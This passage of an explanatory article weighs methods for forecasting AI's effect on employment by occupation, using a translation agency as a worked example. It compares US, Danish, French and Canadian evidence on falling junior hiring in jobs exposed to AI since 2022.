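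These successes are on ordinary questions that resolve within months. A labor forecaster needs answers to conditional questions, such as how many translators the agency will need if prices fall by a third. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions, and experts there still think they are weaker than the best people. AI systems also tend to underestimate AI progress, as people do. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

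#### Intervals and scores

Lee proposes using methods from machine learning for cases where the future may not resemble the data. One, conformal prediction, sets the width of a forecast range from the size of past errors. If nine out of ten earlier forecasts were within 20 percent of the outcome, a range of 20 percent either side of a new forecast should contain the outcome about nine times in ten.

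The agency could base a crude version of the method on BLS's record. BLS's projections for detailed occupations have typically missed by a little over 20 percent, so a reasonable minimum range around the trend forecast of 54 would be 42 to 66. But the agency's lowest forecast is 19, far below that range, because none of those past errors came from a period when software could do nine tenths of an office job. Lee points to versions of the method that work better when conditions drift, but they still need some evidence of the drift, so a forecaster can't rely on them to anticipate a change that has barely started.

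Lee also wants forecasters to score their probabilities repeatedly, with rules such as the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, one common version is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90 percent chance scores 0.81 and one who gave it 60 percent scores 0.36, so the rule penalizes overconfidence more heavily. Lee suggests public competitions in which teams forecast employment by occupation from the same data, with labor economists choosing the questions.

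### One occupation and the whole economy

If the agency shrinks from 50 translators to 41, nine people stop translating there. Some retire, some teach languages, and some check AI output for a law firm. The economy loses nine jobs only if neither these nine people nor anyone else takes up new work. The formula leaves out this new work, so adding up such forecasts for every occupation would overstate the effect on total employment.

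Changes in translators' pay would narrow the range of forecasts. If many agencies need fewer translators, pay will probably fall, making translations cheaper. With a time per word of 0.55 and pay 10 percent lower, the forecast at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 41 to 43. If agencies need more translators than they can find, pay will rise, making translations more expensive. With pay 10 percent higher, the forecast at an elasticity of 1.5 falls from 64 to 58.

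Spending also moves between industries. At 10 cents a word, 30 million words cost the agency's clients $3 million. After the 36 percent price cut, they spend $2.4 million if the elasticity is 0.5, which leaves $600,000 for other things and pays for the work of making them. If the elasticity is 1.5, they spend $3.75 million, and the extra $750,000 must come from other budgets. A forecaster who assumes an elasticity of 1.5 for every product at once is assuming that customers can spend more on everything.

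BLS avoids such adding-up errors by fixing total employment first, but that rules out any effect of AI on the total. The alternative is to give the total a range as well. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected the share of adults who work or look for work to be 59.2 percent in 2050 with slow AI progress and 55.0 percent with rapid progress. That difference is roughly 11 million people in today's population of about 270 million aged 16 and over. The economists also expected unemployment of only 6 percent with rapid progress, so most of the people affected would have stopped looking for work and would not count as unemployed.

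They were far less sure of these figures than of their main forecasts. Assuming rapid progress, their combined 80 percent range for 2050 was about 45 to 65 percent.

### One official figure or several

BLS calls its projections "a potential scenario" but publishes only one, and its August 2026 factsheet on AI mentions no version for faster or slower AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published Karger and colleagues' scenarios, but in a working paper that doesn't represent the bank's views. The Congressional Budget Office projects that 62.2 percent of adults will be in the labor force in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The surveyed economists' main forecast, 58.3 percent, already allows for some effect of AI.

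There is a good case for publishing a single figure. Users can compare it across occupations, states and years. Oregon, for example, builds BLS's research on AI into its own projections (Cunningham and Tauer, 2026, *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*), so a career adviser there can compare local figures with national ones. Researchers can backtest a single figure without arguing over which scenario came true. An adviser with twenty minutes per student has little use for a table of combinations, and politicians could quote whichever scenario suited them. With a single figure, BLS also avoids publishing guesses about faster AI, for which it has no data.

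The weak point in this case is that readers can't see how much of the figure depends on what BLS assumes about AI. Lee disagrees with the more extreme view that nobody needs such forecasts because wages and prices will steer people to the right jobs. Lee replies that wages and prices reflect decisions by companies and workers who are already acting on forecasts. If official forecasts leave out AI, people will take theirs from headlines. Karger and colleagues cite the prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years, and a student has no official range to compare that with.

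The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has taken a partial step toward a range of forecasts by publishing AI exposure categories, because it considers the possible effects of AI "an important component of career planning". But a student who reads that an occupation will grow by 5 percent and has very high exposure can't tell whether the exposure is a reason to doubt the 5 percent or is already included in it.

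The best compromise is probably for BLS to keep its main projection and add a low and a high one for the occupations whose forecasts AI could change most. It could do this with its existing model by varying the technology term in its industry equations and the shares in its staffing patterns. Publishing the values it used would also fill a gap in its current table of adjustments, which gives reasons but not sizes. For the economy as a whole, BLS could vary the participation rate. The economists estimate that this rate would be 2.2 percentage points lower in 2030 with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. With the population BLS projects for 2034, that difference would mean about 6 million fewer people in work, about as many as the 5.9 million jobs BLS expects the economy to add between 2025 and 2035.

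Such ranges would be useful even to people who never look at the method. Using the Metaculus figures, an adviser could tell a student that nursing is likely to grow, since employment rises throughout the middle half of forecast outcomes, and that software development could grow by 5 percent or lose almost a third of its jobs.

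## Checking forecasts against employment data since 2022

The last step of the revised procedure is to compare the forecast with new data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so more than three years of employment figures now cover the period in which companies adopted chatbots. In several countries, employers have hired fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI, but total employment has not fallen much. Economists disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

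### Which figures change first

Suppose a tenth of the translation agency's 50 translators leave each year. Under the trend forecast, the agency needs 51 people after one year, so it hires six. If its translators start using the software and clients respond weakly to lower prices, it needs 49 and hires four. Its staff is 4 percent below the trend forecast, but its hiring is a third below. A forecaster who tracks hiring will therefore notice the error well before one who tracks staff size.

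Job postings can change even earlier, because employers advertise before they hire, and data companies collect online postings continuously. But a posting shows only what an employer intends. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling, so the number of postings may stay steady while hiring falls.

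The next measure is hiring of young workers. Payroll companies record it every month, and researchers can publish results within about two months. But people starting their careers depend most on new openings, so any slowdown in hiring hurts them first, whether or not AI caused it.

Hours can fall before headcount because an employer can cut overtime without dismissing anyone. BLS publishes hours every quarter with its productivity figures, but for broad sectors rather than occupations. Recorded hours also miss some changes, since a salaried translator who finishes the day's work by three o'clock may still be counted as working full time.

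Most forecasts predict headcount by occupation, but that figure is the slowest to arrive. BLS published its May 2025 count in May 2026. It builds each count from employer surveys spread over three years, so a sudden drop shows up only gradually.

### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

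Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of all ages grew by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed group.

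The employment gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young people left or lost those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs.

The kind of AI use also mattered. Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude distinguish tasks people hand over to Claude from tasks it helps them do. Employment of the youngest workers was about 10 percent lower for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of handing tasks over, and had no clear relationship with getting help. This fits the distinction between software that takes over tasks and software that only speeds people up.

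The 19 percent gap has a small effect on total headcount, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. If they were a tenth of an occupation's staff, the gap would reduce its employment by about 2 percent. The gap matters much more to a college that trains beginners than to someone forecasting an occupation's total size.

The gap may also be smaller outside ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms with many AI-exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their sample with the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. In the ADP data, employment growth among the youngest workers between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. In the survey, it was only 2.2 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and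 financial services, where the gaps were 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagreed most on education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau revised the survey's population weights in 2024, which may explain part of the difference.

### Denmark, France and Canada

Comparing occupations can't show whether the firms that use AI are the ones that stopped hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could test this because Denmark's statistics office linked their survey to official records of pay, hours and jobs. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered questions about chatbots. They worked in 11 exposed occupations, such as software development, customer support and accounting. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that hadn't, before and after ChatGPT came out.

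They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent by December 2024. Young people's share of jobs fell in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but it fell just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbot use. The largest effect consistent with their data would explain only 0.14 percentage points of the total fall of about 0.6 points.

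Most of the change they found was in what workers did. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. A translation agency where this happened would have faster translators and the same number of staff.

The Danish result has two limits. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work on their own. Comparing firms also hides any effect that reaches all of them at once. If two translation agencies stop hiring juniors because they expect better software next year, but only one has bought software so far, the comparison will show no effect of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible reason for the decline.

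In *Generative AI* (French central bank, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist more of the work. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that reported heavy AI use had about the same total employment as other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office jobs.

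Statistics Canada concluded in November 2026 that young Canadians were finding it harder to get work but that AI was not necessarily to blame, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics reported that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A forecaster who looked only at exposed jobs would have blamed AI for a much broader decline.

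### Changes inside the job

Headcounts also don't show changes in what employers ask people to do. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They had a language model list the tasks in each posting and judge whether current AI tools could substantially cut the time each task takes. Unlike an ordinary exposure score, this measure can change when employers rewrite a job.

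Average exposure fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 on, 52 percent of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs, and 39.5 percent came from changes in the tasks listed for similar jobs. The rest came from both happening together. For senior jobs, changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 71 percent of the decline.

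A forecaster who relied on fixed exposure scores would therefore miss about two fifths of the shift. But the study doesn't show that AI caused the shift. Average exposure had stopped rising by early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and higher interest rates could have changed which jobs firms advertised. Employers may also rewrite an advertisement without changing the job.

### The occupations BLS flagged

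In November 2024, BLS listed 18 occupations, totaling about 10 million jobs, in which it could reasonably expect AI to affect employment. The Daily Herald article *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that employment in these occupations fell 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total US employment grew 0.8 percent.

A large gain among medical secretaries raised the average. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell 1.6 percent, for the second year in a row. These figures imply that medical secretaries gained more than 100,000 jobs in a year, compared with the 35,300 that BLS projects for the whole decade to 2034. Demand for health care can evidently outweigh the effect of software, at least for a while.

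The table compares that year's changes with the ten-year projections in *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34*.

| Occupation | Change, May 2024 to May 2025 | Projected change, 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −4.8% (−130,180) | −5.5% (−153,700) |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | −1.8% (−31,030) | −1.6% (−30,800) |
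| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, except technical products | −2.3% (−28,670) | +0.3% (+4,400) |
| All occupations | +0.8% | +3.1% |

In one year, customer service employment fell by 85 percent of the decline projected for ten years, and secretary employment fell by the full projected amount. Some occupations had been shrinking quickly for longer. Between May 2022 and May 2025, the number of credit authorizers, checkers and clerks fell by 26.2 percent and the number of sales engineers by 13.2 percent. BLS projects that from 2024 to 2034 credit authorizers will decline by 6.2 percent and sales engineers will grow by 5.5 percent. Its 2023–33 projections were just as gradual, with claims adjusters and credit analysts each declining by about 4 percent.

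One year of data still can't show whether a ten-year projection is right. If customer service employment keeps falling by 4.8 percent a year, it will be 39 percent lower after ten years, and the projection will have been badly wrong. If it stays at its current level, the ten-year decline will be 4.8 percent, and the projection will have been almost exactly right. The two columns also measure slightly different things, since the annual count leaves out self-employed people and the projections include them.

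### Interest rates, the hiring boom and offshoring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies that borrow to grow hire less when rates rise. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that AI is not the cause of young American workers' troubles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested interest rates and other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table uses firms they could follow from January 2018.

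| Adjustment | Shortfall in employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds, most exposed jobs compared with least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening after rates peaked. But the test is weaker than it looks because its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs.

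Adjusting for education makes the largest difference. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, so a problem that affected all new graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. But if AI replaces knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 18 and 9 points as the two ends of a range. With all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance.

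Employers hired heavily for office jobs early in the pandemic and later cut back, which could explain a decline without any AI. In the ADP data, exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The end of the hiring boom accounts for the first 13 points of that loss, which brought exposed jobs back to about their earlier level by November 2022. They kept falling behind for more than three years after that, which a return to normal doesn't explain. But exposed jobs had also diverged from others before chatbots existed, so the later loss could still have causes other than AI.

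**Offshoring.** If people can do a job from home, an employer can often hire someone abroad to do it, so offshoring could also explain the decline in junior jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this indirectly by looking at jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Young workers did worse in the more AI-exposed of these jobs too, so offshoring probably isn't the whole explanation. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and fewer junior jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the ADP data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement probably comes from the data.

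The Danish design accounts for all three explanations. Two Danish accounting firms face the same interest rates and the same end to the pandemic boom, and can send work to the same countries. If only the one with chatbots cut its hiring, AI would be the likely reason. But the design can't detect effects that AI has on both firms.

### Where the studies agree and clash

Studies in the United States, Denmark and France all find that young people are losing ground in exposed jobs while total employment holds up. In the United States and France, the change came from less hiring rather than more departures. Researchers have also found less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United Kingdom, according to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence that college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California have lost their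 jobs more often.

The studies disagree about the cause. The US study finds the largest declines where people hand tasks over to AI, a pattern we would not expect from interest rates or remote work. The Danish study finds the same decline whether or not a workplace promotes chatbots. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because the US gap kept widening for a year and a half after the Danish records end. Employers may also have hired less because of what they expected from AI rather than how they used it, in which case both findings could be right.

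Surveys of employers give mixed evidence. Banque de France (2026) reports that euro-area manufacturers and service firms that use AI more tend to expect faster employment growth. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that the firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that researchers can't yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly.

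The evidence is strong enough to justify lowering a forecast of entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI, but not to justify a large cut in the forecast for total employment. Forecasters can lower the entry-level figure without being certain of the cause, because next year's graduates will face fewer openings either way.

### When to change which input

A forecaster can use BLS's usual error for a detailed occupation, a little over 20 percent after a decade, to separate a failing forecast from an ordinary bad year. If that error builds up evenly, it grows by about 2 percent a year. If it comes from unrelated good and bad years, it grows with the square root of time, to about 6 percent after one year and 9 percent after two. An error below 2 percent a year is therefore ordinary, and an error above 6 percent in one year or 9 percent in two is a good reason to revise the forecast. Between those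 levels, the forecaster should widen the forecast range and wait for another year's data.

Customer service falls between them. BLS's projection implies that its share of all jobs will shrink by about 0.9 percent a year, but the share shrank by 5.6 percent in the year to May 2025, leaving it nearly 5 percent below the projected level. Another year like that would widen the gap to about 9 percent, and BLS should then lower the occupation's share in its staffing patterns.

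Which inputs to change depends on the type of gap between the forecast and the employment data. The thresholds below are rules of thumb, except the one for an occupation's share of jobs, which comes from BLS's record.

| Gap between forecast and data | How large and how lasting | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Any size, one quarter | Nothing yet, but check hiring |
| Hiring of young workers, compared with less exposed jobs | A fifth or more, for four quarters | Forecast of entry-level hiring, and the probability of fast software |
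| Measured time per unit of work | 10 percent or more, for two quarters | Time per unit |
| Response of orders to a price cut | The same result in two price tests | Elasticity of demand |
| Occupation's share of jobs | Over 6 percent after one year, or 9 percent after two | Staffing pattern |
| Employment in exposed and unexposed jobs alike | Any size, for four quarters | Expected output, not the effect of AI |

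Comparing exposed jobs with less exposed ones keeps a recession, or a general decline like Canada's, from looking like an effect of AI. Waiting four quarters before changing the forecast of entry-level hiring avoids mistaking the yearly cycle of graduate recruitment for a trend.

Suppose the agency expected its translators to need 91 percent of the old time per word after one year, but its timed samples show 82 percent for two quarters in a row. That is 10 percent less than expected and matches the agency's plan for the second year. The managers should move the rest of the software schedule one year earlier. If the elasticity is 0.5, they will then need 40 translators in the fourth year instead of 44. They should leave the elasticity alone until they have run a price test, because the timed samples don't measure how much clients will buy.
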